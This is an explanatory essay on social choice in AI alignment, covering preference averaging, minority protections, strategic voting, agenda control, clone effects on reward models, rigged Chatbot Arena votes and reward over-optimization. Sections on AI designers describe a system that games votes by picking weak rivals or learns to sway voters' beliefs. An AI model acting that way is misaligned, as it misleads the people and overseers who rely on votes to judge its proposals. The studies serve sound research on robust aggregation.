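
Noothigattu and colleagues, who built the voting system based on the Moral Machine's car dilemmas, summarized each participant's views as a list of weights on features of an outcome, such as the ages of the people saved, and then averaged the lists. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyze this averaging with a mathematical model instead of data from the Moral Machine website. The model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. In the model, the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions.

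Feffer and colleagues ask how often the averaged arrow matches the minority's choice when the two groups disagree. This fraction is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If the minority is 30 percent of the population and the groups' arrows are at right angles, the averaged arrow lies 23 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90, or about 26 percent, of disputes. If the groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority wins only about 13 percent. Its influence therefore falls further below its share of the population as the angle between the groups' arrows grows.

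These figures assume that both groups report their views honestly. The majority can always choose a report that brings the average back to its own true view, whatever the minority reports. In the right-angle case, if the minority is honest, the majority need only tilt its reported arrow about 25 degrees from its true view, in the direction away from the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that there may be no stable pair of fixed reports, but that whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

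A majority vote on each dilemma would also give the minority nothing, so averaging treats it better than voting does when people report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues made the model's groups unrealistically uniform to isolate the effect of averaging. The result is a warning about the method, but the percentages are not estimates of how any real group of Moral Machine users would fare.

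### When a minority has some protection

Koster and colleagues replied that the poorer players were the majority in their game, so majority rule tended to reduce inequality there. The head player also had some protection because the others needed that player's coins, as the failure of the rule trained on rational players showed.

Suppose the head player has 10 coins and the three tail players have 4 each. We can then work out how much this protection is worth to a self-interested head player. If everyone contributes everything, the fund pays out 35.2 coins. The tail players could give the head player just over 10 coins, barely enough to make contributing worthwhile, and keep about 8.4 each. If the head player contributes nothing, the tail players get 6.4 each. So they have a selfish reason to leave the head player about 10 coins, but not the full 16 that the head player's contribution produces.

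A poor minority has much less to withhold. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and one has 4. If the three take everything except the 4 coins needed to keep the poorer player contributing, they get 16.8 each. If the poorer player boycotts, they still get 16 each, a loss of less than 5 percent, whereas the tail players in the original game lose 24 percent in a boycott.

Neither protection applies to a minority that is worse off than the majority and either has nothing the majority needs or cannot withhold it. Someone on a kidney waiting list cannot bargain by refusing to take part, and neither can a taxpayer whom the law compels to pay. The worker whom the other two kept outvoting in Karten and colleagues' tax simulation had neither protection. The way the group makes its decisions has to protect minorities like these.

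### Asking how much people care

If the problem is that votes omit strength of preference, the obvious remedy is to collect that information. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do so without a rating scale. Developers can ask each person for two comparisons instead of one, ask them to pick the best of three answers, or record how long they take to decide.

The earlier example with β equal to 5 shows how a second comparison helps. Suppose each person compares A with two different rivals. If everyone were indifferent among all the answers, 25 percent would choose A both times. With the passionate 20 percent in the population, about 31 percent do, because those people choose A almost every time. The single comparisons are evenly split in both cases, so only a method that tracks who made which choices can distinguish the two populations. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons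 per person do not improve the worst case for either RLHF or Nash learning, which pool the choices without using the record of who made them.

An institution that knows people's stakes must still choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies the values together, favors the first answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A stricter measure, max-min, ranks outcomes only by how the worst-off person fares. It would reject the reform that takes 2 units from each of 49 people, but also one that gives 99 people 10 units each and takes a tenth of a unit from the last person. Under any of these measures, people have a reason to exaggerate if they know how their answers will count.

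### Requiring more votes

Requiring a two-thirds majority would block the 51 to 49 reform. By the formula above, any reform that did pass would raise total welfare as long as the average loss was less than twice the average gain. But the threshold would also block the version in which 51 people gain 2 and 49 lose 1. The threshold protects whoever benefits from existing rules, including a privileged minority, but does not help a minority that existing rules already harm or one too small to block the vote.

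### Setting a floor under everyone

Constitutions deal with this problem by protecting some rights from being voted away. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for hard constraints in AI systems for the related reason that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another when a system adds the scores together.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such floors into training. The paper measures each person's welfare relative to a system that decides every question by a coin flip. If people's values are weighted sums of known features, everyone's welfare is determined by a short list of numbers, which the paper calls the system's impact. Finding the highest average welfare that leaves nobody below a chosen floor is then a standard linear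 optimization problem. The solution amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

In an invented case with two questions, Group 1 has 60 percent of the people. It gains 3 if it wins the first question and 1 if it wins the second. Group 2 gains 2 and 1, respectively. A group that loses a question loses as much as it would have gained by winning.

| Floor | First question | Second question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
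|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Group 1 wins | Group 1 wins | +4 | −3 | 1.2 |
| −1 | Group 1 wins | Group 2 wins | +2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | Group 1 wins three times in four | Group 2 wins | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person decides each question, would give Group 1 an average of 0.8 and Group 2 −0.6. The minority gets its proportional share of decisions but still ends up worse off than under coin flips. This also bears on RLHF, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to everyone's pooled labels has the same effect on welfare as letting a random labeler answer each question, provided that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.

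The team applied these methods to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, car dilemmas and language model answers. Among 2,387 people who had compared language model answers, maximizing average welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some worse off than coin flips would have. The floors removed harm beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people whose preferences conflicted with most others' accounted for that loss.

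Random dictatorship has unbounded distortion in theory, because it can repeatedly sacrifice a small group with a great deal at stake to a large group that hardly cares. Its losses in the four datasets were limited because preferences in them did not have that structure. All these results depend on the chosen features capturing what people value. Wojtowicz and colleagues also note that floors give power to whoever sets them, but do not say who should set them.

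### Vetoes in proportion to size

A group can instead protect minorities by letting them block options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a society could decide which options to permit before making a final choice among them. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable.

Under the paper's proportional veto, a group with a share s of the population can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and prefers more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it. With ten options, 30 percent of the population can block two if they all rank those two last and find both unacceptable. People who object to different options can't combine their shares to block one.

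Dong and colleagues compared this with a majority threshold, which permits everything that at least half the people find acceptable. In 50 of 319 cases where people judged four AI-written responses to an ethical prompt, the threshold permitted at least one option that a minority could have blocked with its proportional veto. The same happened in 37 of 60 cases built from 301 people's views on who should receive a kidney, each with 100 possible recipients. It never happened in nine political elections or in 60 cases based on the Moral Machine, so how often the two rules conflict depends heavily on the subject.

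The veto had the opposite weakness. In 52 of the 319 cases, and in all the kidney, election and Moral Machine cases, it permitted options that most people found unacceptable. In the typical election, the least popular option it permitted was acceptable to only 4 percent of voters.

The team's preferred rule divides the group's size by the number of people who accept the option, rather than by the whole population. If 30 people out of 100 object and 70 accept, the ratio is 30/70, or 43 percent, so the 30 can block their worst four options out of ten. A group of 10 is guaranteed to block only 11 percent of the options, close to its proportional share, while the rule always blocks an option that a majority rejects. The rule passed both tests in every dataset.

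It still permitted options that some people rejected when other options were acceptable to everyone, so Dong and colleagues add a step that compares the remaining options in pairs. They also assume that people are honest. Since the veto covers a fraction of the list, its value depends on what is on the list. If someone adds several options that the minority hates, the minority may use up its veto on the worst of them and have to tolerate the rest.

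### Giving different groups different answers

A chatbot can sometimes serve both a majority and a minority. If half its users value only answer X and the other half only answer Y, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, but a model that is given each user's type can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to do this for a list of named groups, which may overlap. Each group gets the welfare guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but small groups need more.

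They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The groups included people with children, people who work from home and people in a particular age range. For the group that fared worst, the new method had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Methods that used one policy for everyone raised average welfare above the random level but lowered it for several groups.

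The simulated choices always followed the ratings. Under that condition the worst-case bound for Nash learning is infinite, so its 1.28 also shows how far typical losses can be from the theoretical maximum. The results apply to groups that Brodkey and colleagues picked partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings. A minority that nobody names in advance gets no guarantee of its own. The method also cannot help where everyone has to live under one rule, such as a tax schedule or a common fund, because the groups cannot each have the version they prefer.

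## Strategic voting and control of the ballot

The examples so far assume that voters rank the options honestly. In the 30/40/30 example, honest ballots under ranked pairs elect rule B, which gives Group 3 nothing. Group 3's true ranking is C, A, B. If its members instead report A, C, B, rule A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it wins and Group 3 gets 40 percent of the fund. Group 2 then gets nothing, and it cannot reverse the result by changing its own ballots, because 60 of the 100 ballots put A first.

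The lie works even if only 11 of Group 3's 30 members tell it. C's majority over A then shrinks from 70 votes to 59. That is now the smallest of the three majorities, so ranked pairs drops it and A wins. The same lie works under Borda's points system, but 21 members have to tell it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that changing the voting method will not eliminate strategic voting. Their theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options can win and no one voter always decides the outcome, then for some combination of preferences, a voter can get a better result by misreporting their own. A rule under which this can never happen is called strategyproof.

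Each voter can be thought of as choosing from a menu of all the options they could still bring about once everyone else has voted. Under a strategyproof rule, voters always get their favorite option on this menu, and their own ballot cannot enlarge it. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this idea, which goes back to the economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, to describe strategyproof ways of training AI systems.

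If Ann and Ben use a strategyproof rule to choose among X, Y and Z, and each option can win, then Z must win whenever both rank it first. Because Z can win, some pair of ballots elects it. If Ann replaces her ballot in that pair with any ballot that ranks Z first, Z must still win, since otherwise she could get Z by casting her old ballot. The same is true when Ben then replaces his.

Suppose Ann ranks the options X, Z, Y, and her ballot leaves Ben a menu with Y but not Z. If Ben ranks them Z, Y, X, he gets Y. But if Ann pretended that Z was her favorite, both ballots would put Z first and Z would win. Ann prefers Z to Y, so the rule isn't strategyproof. Similar arguments rule out the other partial menus, so Ben's menu must be either Ann's favorite alone, which makes Ann the dictator, or every option, which makes Ben the dictator. The proof extends to any number of voters.

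### How often a lie pays

The theorem guarantees that for some combination of preferences, a voter can get an outcome they prefer by lying, but such combinations could be very rare or very hard to recognize. Later work addresses both possibilities.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, prove that a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to electing only two of the three options. For four or more options, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, consider rules that treat all options alike. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance that some voter could gain by lying is at least

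10^(−4) × ε² × n^(−3) × q^(−30)

where n is the number of voters, q is the number of options and ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) proves a similar but even smaller bound for rules that may favor some options.

With ten voters and four options, the minimum chance guaranteed by Isaksson and colleagues' formula is less than 1 in 10^25, so it is useless as an estimate. The formula matters because this minimum shrinks only as a power of the number of voters and options. Some researchers had hoped to protect elections by using rules under which finding a successful lie takes an impractical amount of computation. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that this approach cannot hide every opportunity to lie successfully.

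Experiments give a better idea of the practical risk. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to act as a single dishonest voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and a kind of opinion poll, such as each candidate's number of first places or the margins in all the head-to-head votes, and then chose which ranking to submit.

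Borda's system was easy to manipulate even with limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was much harder to manipulate, although a voter who knew every other ballot could have gained quite a lot by doing so. The most resistant of the eight methods were Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest majority in each cycle. Ranked pairs was not among the eight, but it always picks one of Split Cycle's winners.

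In the 30/40/30 example, strategic voting can hurt a group that is wrong about which rule would win. Suppose Group 2 actually ranked the rules C, B, A. An honest vote would then elect C, Group 3's favorite. If Group 3 mistakenly expected B to win and reported A, C, B, rule A would win instead, and Group 3's share of the fund would fall from 60 percent to 40 percent.

These results concern one voter acting alone, who can almost never change the result of a large election. A group of voters with the same interests can change it, as Group 3 did, if its members know roughly how everyone else will vote and can agree on what to report.

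### Ways around the theorem

The theorem requires at least three options that can win. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you like less can only help that option win.

It also assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that when preferences are single-peaked, a group can use a rule under which no voter gains by misreporting. In the earlier example, five people want to divide 0, 25, 50, 100 and 100 percent of a fund equally. If the group uses the average, which is 55, the person who wants 50 can get 50 by reporting 25. If it uses the median, which is 50, the person who wants 25 cannot gain, because any report below 50 leaves the median unchanged and any report above 50 moves it farther from 25.

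Moulin's result also covers groups that add fixed ballots before taking the median. A group can therefore build in a preference for the status quo without giving anyone a reason to lie. For example, adding two ballots at 0 would lower the result to 25.

When a policy has several adjustable parts, a group can take a separate median for each part, but this is strategyproof only if nobody's ideal setting for one part depends on the others. Tax rates may not meet this condition, because someone who wants a high top rate when low earners pay little may want a lower top rate when low earners pay a lot.

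Another solution is random dictatorship, which elects the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot. The voters need not all have the same chance of being drawn. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so each voter does best by putting their true favorite first. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and no limits on preferences, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof method that elects an option whenever every voter puts it first.

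A random ballot, however, can never elect a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose three people each have a different favorite that is worth 10 to them and nothing to the others, while a shared option is worth 9 to everyone. Drawing a ballot produces a total value of 10, while the shared option would produce 27.

### The lottery in the Democratic AI study

The vote-weighted lottery in the fund game is the same as drawing one of the four ballots at random, so players had no opportunity to vote strategically, as Koster and colleagues write.

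An ordinary majority vote between two rules would also have been strategyproof, but it gives players less reason to vote carefully. A player who expects the other three to agree loses nothing by voting at random or in protest. Under the lottery, every vote has the same effect on the odds, which is useful when researchers want to use the votes as data.

But the lottery sometimes imposes an unpopular rule. When a group splits three to one, 62.5 percent of players on average get the rule they voted for, compared with 75 percent under majority rule. This would matter a great deal for a tax system, though it hardly matters for four rounds of a game.

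### Who decides the order of the votes

Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes choose the result without lying. We have seen that when two of the three rules face each other and the winner then faces the third, honest voting elects the rule that enters last. But voters who know the agenda may consider the second vote when casting their first.

| First vote | Rule that enters last | Winner if everyone votes honestly | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
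|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

In the first row, Group 1 likes A best, but it can see that A would lose to C in the second vote, while B would beat C. Group 1 prefers B to C, so it votes for B in the first round. Group 2 also votes for B, and B wins. Looking ahead changes the result of every agenda, but each rule still wins under one of them. A chair who knows whether voters look ahead can therefore get any of the three rules by choosing the agenda.

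Agendas also affect real groups. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, began with a vote by their own flying club on the size and makeup of its aircraft fleet. They then ran laboratory experiments in which committees narrowed a list by voting between sets of options. Their model allowed for voters who follow different decision rules, some less farsighted than others. The results indicated that the club's decision was not due to chance. Plott and Levine concluded that, in some circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not know how broad those circumstances were.

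Conversation may limit the agenda's influence on outcomes, because members who can talk may notice what the chair is doing and agree on a response. According to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the influence is clear when committee members can hardly talk to each other, but less certain elsewhere. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, studied committees that voted one by one on a known series of proposals. Members traded votes, which favored the early proposals, and chairs arranged the order to suit themselves. The other members did little to punish the chairs, because chairs were more likely than ordinary members to return support.

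### When the designer also picks the rival

An AI designer that chooses which rule its own proposal will face has the same power as the chair. In the 30/40/30 example, it can get A adopted by pairing it with B, B by pairing it with C, and C by pairing it with A, each time with at least 60 percent of an honest vote. The designer need not intend to manipulate the outcome. If it controls both sides of the ballot and training rewards it for the votes its proposals receive, proposing weak rivals is an easy way to improve its score.

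Koster's team kept that choice for themselves, and mostly used it in ways that made it harder for their own system to win. They recruited the most voters for the contest they expected to be hardest, against the liberal egalitarian rule. They also fixed the number of participants in advance, so they could not stop collecting votes when the results favored the AI rule. Half the groups played under the AI rule first and half played under it second. Because everyone had practiced under an equal split, the team also ran checks in which people played under the libertarian rule before trying the two competing rules. The AI rule still won in the conditions they checked.

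A public institution would need similar protections, including a right for people other than the designer to nominate rivals, though an open list creates another problem.

### Copies of an option

Suppose someone who wants rule C adds a slightly worse version of it, C2, to the 30/40/30 ballot, and every voter ranks C2 just below C. With four options, Borda's system gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third.

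| Rule | Points before C2 joins | Points afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 120 |
| B | 110 | 180 |
| C | 100 | 200 |
| C2 | – | 100 |

C now wins instead of B, although nobody has changed their mind about the original rules. Each rule gains a point from every voter who prefers it to C2. All 100 voters prefer C to C2, its inferior copy, but only 70 prefer B to C2. Ranked pairs still elects B.

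If the copies are instead as good as the original, so that voters split evenly between any two versions of B, adding three of them makes A win under Borda. A beats each version by 60 to 40, so each added copy gives A more points than it gives the other versions of B, which only tie with it.

Reward models have the same weakness, because standard training ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that copies are especially common here, because a language model asked for many answers to one prompt tends to produce a few basic answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer in the data depends on how developers sample and filter responses, and has little to do with what people want. Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with. Whoever generates the responses can therefore influence which one wins, even by accident.

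*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turns robustness to clones into a formal test. If someone adds a response that is nearly identical to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of the other responses should barely change. Standard RLHF fails this test. The paper's solution is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses.

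Suppose responses are points on a line from 0 to 1, with one at 0.25 and another at 0.75. Each is the nearest response for half the line, so each has a weight of 0.5. If someone adds a copy of the second response at 0.76, the response at 0.25 keeps its weight of 0.5, while the original and its copy split the other 0.5 into 0.255 and 0.245.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this version passes the test, provided that people's preferences change smoothly as responses become less similar. But someone has to define similarity, so the fix moves some power from the people who generate the responses to the people who choose that definition. For example, "Take this drug with alcohol" and "Don't take this drug with alcohol" differ by one word but give opposite advice. A measure based on wording would treat them as near-copies and could reduce the influence of both.

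Methods based on pairwise votes are not completely immune to the addition of similar options. Adding an exact copy of an option does not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, no matter how similar it is.

### Rigged votes on model leaderboards

The theorems above assume that each person has one ballot. Whoever runs a public website has to enforce this, and may not know who the voters are.

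In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging by adding false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 language models. An attacker who votes dishonestly only when a favored model appears has few opportunities, because any one model takes part in only about 1 percent of comparisons. But Chatbot Arena's leaderboard calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the favored model's score. By rigging those votes too, the simulated attacker could improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes.

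*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also used a simulated leaderboard. In one test, an attacker moved the lowest-ranked model up one place by casting 126 false votes in comparisons involving that model, and up 50 places by casting 1,246. The model had only 2,443 genuine votes, so the attacker had relatively few to outweigh.

Chatbot Arena already tried to prevent rigging by hiding the models' names, looking for automated voters and unusual voting patterns, and discarding votes when an answer revealed which model had written it. Min and colleagues, who had warned the site in September 2024, tested several defenses and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. Both studies date from January 2025, so they do not show how easy the leaderboard is to rig today.

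### Labelers who try to steer the model

The people who label data for RLHF may also have reasons to lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labelers and two answers. One labeler cares only about, say, brevity, and the other only about detail. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, while answer Y scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. A method that adds up the labelers' values for each answer picks X, which totals 1, over Y, which totals 0.75.

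The first labeler can change this by pretending to dislike detail. If this labeler's choices imply a weight of 0.7 on brevity and −0.7 on detail, the apparent totals are 0.5 for X and 0.525 for Y. The method then picks Y, which raises the first labeler's true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one published method, a single dishonest labeler can in the worst case eliminate nearly all the welfare the best policy would have produced.

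Preventing such lies completely can also greatly reduce welfare. With k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is 1 percent with 100 labelers. The proof treats RLHF as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one labeler or choose between only two responses. That labeler's favorite may be worthless to everyone else, and the two permitted responses may be worthless to everyone.

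Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie in exchange for a better result. Their method adapts Moulin's median:

1. Estimate how much weight each labeler gives to each feature of a response, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, considering every combination of weights within those margins.
3. Judge each possible policy by the combination that makes it look worst.
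4. Choose the policy that does best on this pessimistic test.

An exaggerated weight has little effect on a median. The method also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which keeps the medians from interfering with each other. The most a labeler can gain by lying is then proportional to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the things the model might do.

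The bound on lost welfare has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Adding labelers (k) reduces the first part but increases the second. If developers doubled the number of labelers, they would need four times as many comparisons from each person (n), or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part constant. The first part relies on the median being close to the average. If 60 labelers out of 100 care nothing about a feature and 40 care a lot, the median weight is zero, so the method gives the feature no weight.

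Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about standard RLHF, but they study an easier problem. In their model, every question is a choice between two responses, and a person's total welfare is the sum of their gains and losses across questions. A separate vote on each question is then strategyproof, because only the side a person takes counts and lying about one question cannot help with another. Standard RLHF, which acts like a randomly chosen labeler in this model, is also strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the questions in training match those in use.

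Real labelers are less consistent, so they can exaggerate their preferences. Someone with a slight preference for an answer might honestly choose it 55 percent of the time, but would have more influence by choosing it every time. If everyone did this, vote shares would no longer reflect how much people care. The welfare guarantees in Gölz and colleagues' analysis depend on that information, so strategic labeling could weaken them even if labelers never pick the answer they like less. This inference combines the two models, and neither paper tests it.

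Developers could instead pay people in a way that rewards honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that most payment schemes deal with a single round of labeling. When a platform collects labels continuously and adjusts how much it trusts each worker, workers have more chances to build up influence and then use it. Most existing methods for adjusting trust assume workers are honest.

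### People who know that their play trains the designer

The lottery in the fund game gave players a reason to vote honestly on the two rules on the ballot. But Koster's team also added new games to the data for its simulated players, so people's behavior could affect rules designed later.

If the head players know this and want better terms in future, they could stop contributing sooner than they otherwise would. The simulated head players would learn to do the same, and the designer would have to pay them more to keep the fund growing. An honest vote at the end of the game would not prevent this, because the false information is in the contributions.

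The study's participants had little reason to distort their play to influence the designer. They did not know that an AI system was involved, each was one of thousands, and the researchers used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part again. The members of a real institution would usually live under the next version of its rules. They might also learn to cooperate against the designer. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulations of repeated auctions in which bidders that learned from experience began to collude, more often when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether people would distort their play to influence an AI designer.

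One possible defense comes from machine-designed auctions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes designers trained with a penalty for "regret", the most that a participant could have gained by lying. At each step, the computer searches for the most profitable lie and adjusts the rules to make it less profitable. If the search misses the best lie, the rules can seem during training to prevent profitable lying but still fail against a participant who finds it. This method would be harder to apply to the fund game, because a lie told through contributions benefits the liar only after the designer has been retrained.

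Developers could also gather training data from people who will never live under the resulting rule. Those people would have no incentive to distort it, but they might play or vote differently from the people who will live under it.

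## Designs that win votes without serving the voters

A vote between two fixed rules is evidence about which one people prefer. The evidence is weaker if a capable system has searched thousands of possible rules for the one that wins the most votes, because the search also finds rules that win for other reasons.

One risk comes from the simulated voters used in training. If they favor certain rules more than real people would, the AI designer will learn to propose those rules. A real election exposes this problem because the rules do badly with people. The other risk is that the designer learns to influence what real voters believe or notice. Its rules then win real elections too, so another election of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

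### Pushing a predictor too far

Suppose the true vote shares of a designer's possible drafts average 50 percent and typically vary by 3 points (their standard deviation). A predictor estimates each share with an error that typically varies by 4 points. If both follow bell curves and are independent, a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive gives the part of a draft's predicted lead that is real:

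3² / (3² + 4²) = 36 percent

A draft predicted to win 65 percent of the vote should therefore win about 55.4 percent. The 9.6-point shortfall comes from choosing a draft that the predictor happened to overrate.

Under these assumptions, choosing a draft with a higher prediction still helps, only by less than promised. Gao and colleagues found that real training can do worse. Because human judgments are expensive, they let a large reward model play the part of the public and label 100,000 comparisons. Smaller models learned to predict its preferences, and the team then optimized a language model's answers against those predictions. The predicted score kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and fell. This is called over-optimization. When the team generated many answers and kept the one with the best prediction, the true gain followed the formula

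R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the predictor. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has vanished. One likely reason is that hard optimization leads to unusual answers, unlike those the predictor learned from.

More data postpones the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

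√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of d. Moving farther from the original model therefore stops paying once K reaches about log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

The proof assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which answers will matter later. New votes on a designer's latest drafts violate that assumption, so they may be more useful than the same number of extra votes on old drafts.

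### Rules that nobody has lived under

Simulated people learn from how real people behaved under existing rules, so their behavior is least reliable under new ones. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that imitating past behavior fails to predict sudden shifts across a whole group. For example, telephone ownership jumps once enough people have telephones, and data from the early years would not predict the jump. Researchers can instead infer people's goals and assume that they pursue them, but people rarely reveal what they would do in situations that seldom arise. The rule that Koster's team trained on rational players lost votes because of a wrong prediction of this kind.

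The HCMD-zero project dealt with this by collecting new human games after each round of training. Balaguer and colleagues measured how quickly the simulated players went out of date. Players built from the first two rounds of data predicted contributions in the fourth round about 23 percent worse than players also trained on that round, and players built from three rounds did about 14 percent worse. The team also limited the designer to 2,000 training steps in each early cycle and allowed 10,000 only in the last. This kept the designer from moving far beyond the behavior the simulated players had learned until new games showed how people responded to the latest rule.

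### Language models as stand-in voters

Language models may offer a shortcut because they can respond to a description of a rule that nobody has tried, but their answers about different settings need not be consistent with each other. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) contrasts them with good economic theories, whose internal logic connects their predictions across settings.

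The test closest to the fund game supports that doubt. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 250 games with a common fund, under combinations of rules absent from their earlier data. On their scale, 0 means no better than assuming people contribute at random, and 100 means as close to the results as another group of people would be. The language model scored −1.0 unaided and between −8.7 and 18.6 when given general-purpose descriptions of people.

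The score rose to 65.5 when each simulated player was told how sharply a real person had cut contributions in earlier play after others behaved badly. Adding every other trait the team could identify did not clearly help. Profiles taken from a different type of game sometimes made predictions worse than no profile at all. *General Social Agents* (2025) offers another partial remedy. Its simulated people, built on economic theory, matched real ones better than plain GPT-4o did in 31 of 40 decisions in new games.

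Language models can predict individual political choices less accurately than a simple guess that everyone picks the more popular proposal. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave three models the same pairs of policy proposals that 1,991 Chilean adults had judged. On held-out choices, the models matched the person they were imitating 53 to 61 percent of the time, while the simple guess was right 68 percent of the time. Across Chile, France and Brazil, swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12 to 31 percent of the models' choices. A designer that controlled the order could win many of these simulated votes without improving its rule.

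Simulated voters are also too alike. In the main comparisons, the spread of their preferences was at most 10.5 percent of the human spread. *CrowdLLM* (2025) describes a similar problem in earlier work, where simulated ballots were concentrated on a few options and many options got no votes. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found that in 77 percent of cases, GPT-4o-mini came closer to real poll results when asked to estimate a whole group's answers than when asked to play individuals.

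Giving a model detailed information about a person does not necessarily fix this. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 studies in which each model received one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the model's answers and that person's was only 0.20.

High accuracy can hide large errors in vote shares. If a model gets 15 votes in 100 wrong, the mistakes may cancel out, or they may all favor the same candidate and add 15 points to that candidate's share. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested two models on voters in three US presidential elections. The models were right about 85 percent of the time, but their vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the majority answer did not help, because the model tended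 to repeat its mistakes. Telling a model to be fair could double the error for a group.

Stereotyping is one cause of such errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report that political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent among simulated Americans. On questions about values in 63 countries, four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple prediction from demographic data, and the larger models did not solve the problem. A designer trained on such simulated voters might try to win over voting blocs that barely exist in the real population.

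Results were better in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), where GPT-4o models estimated party vote shares in a 2021 Czech election about as accurately as late opinion polls had. But the models may have learned about that election in training, and a designer needs predictions about rules that have no past results to learn from.

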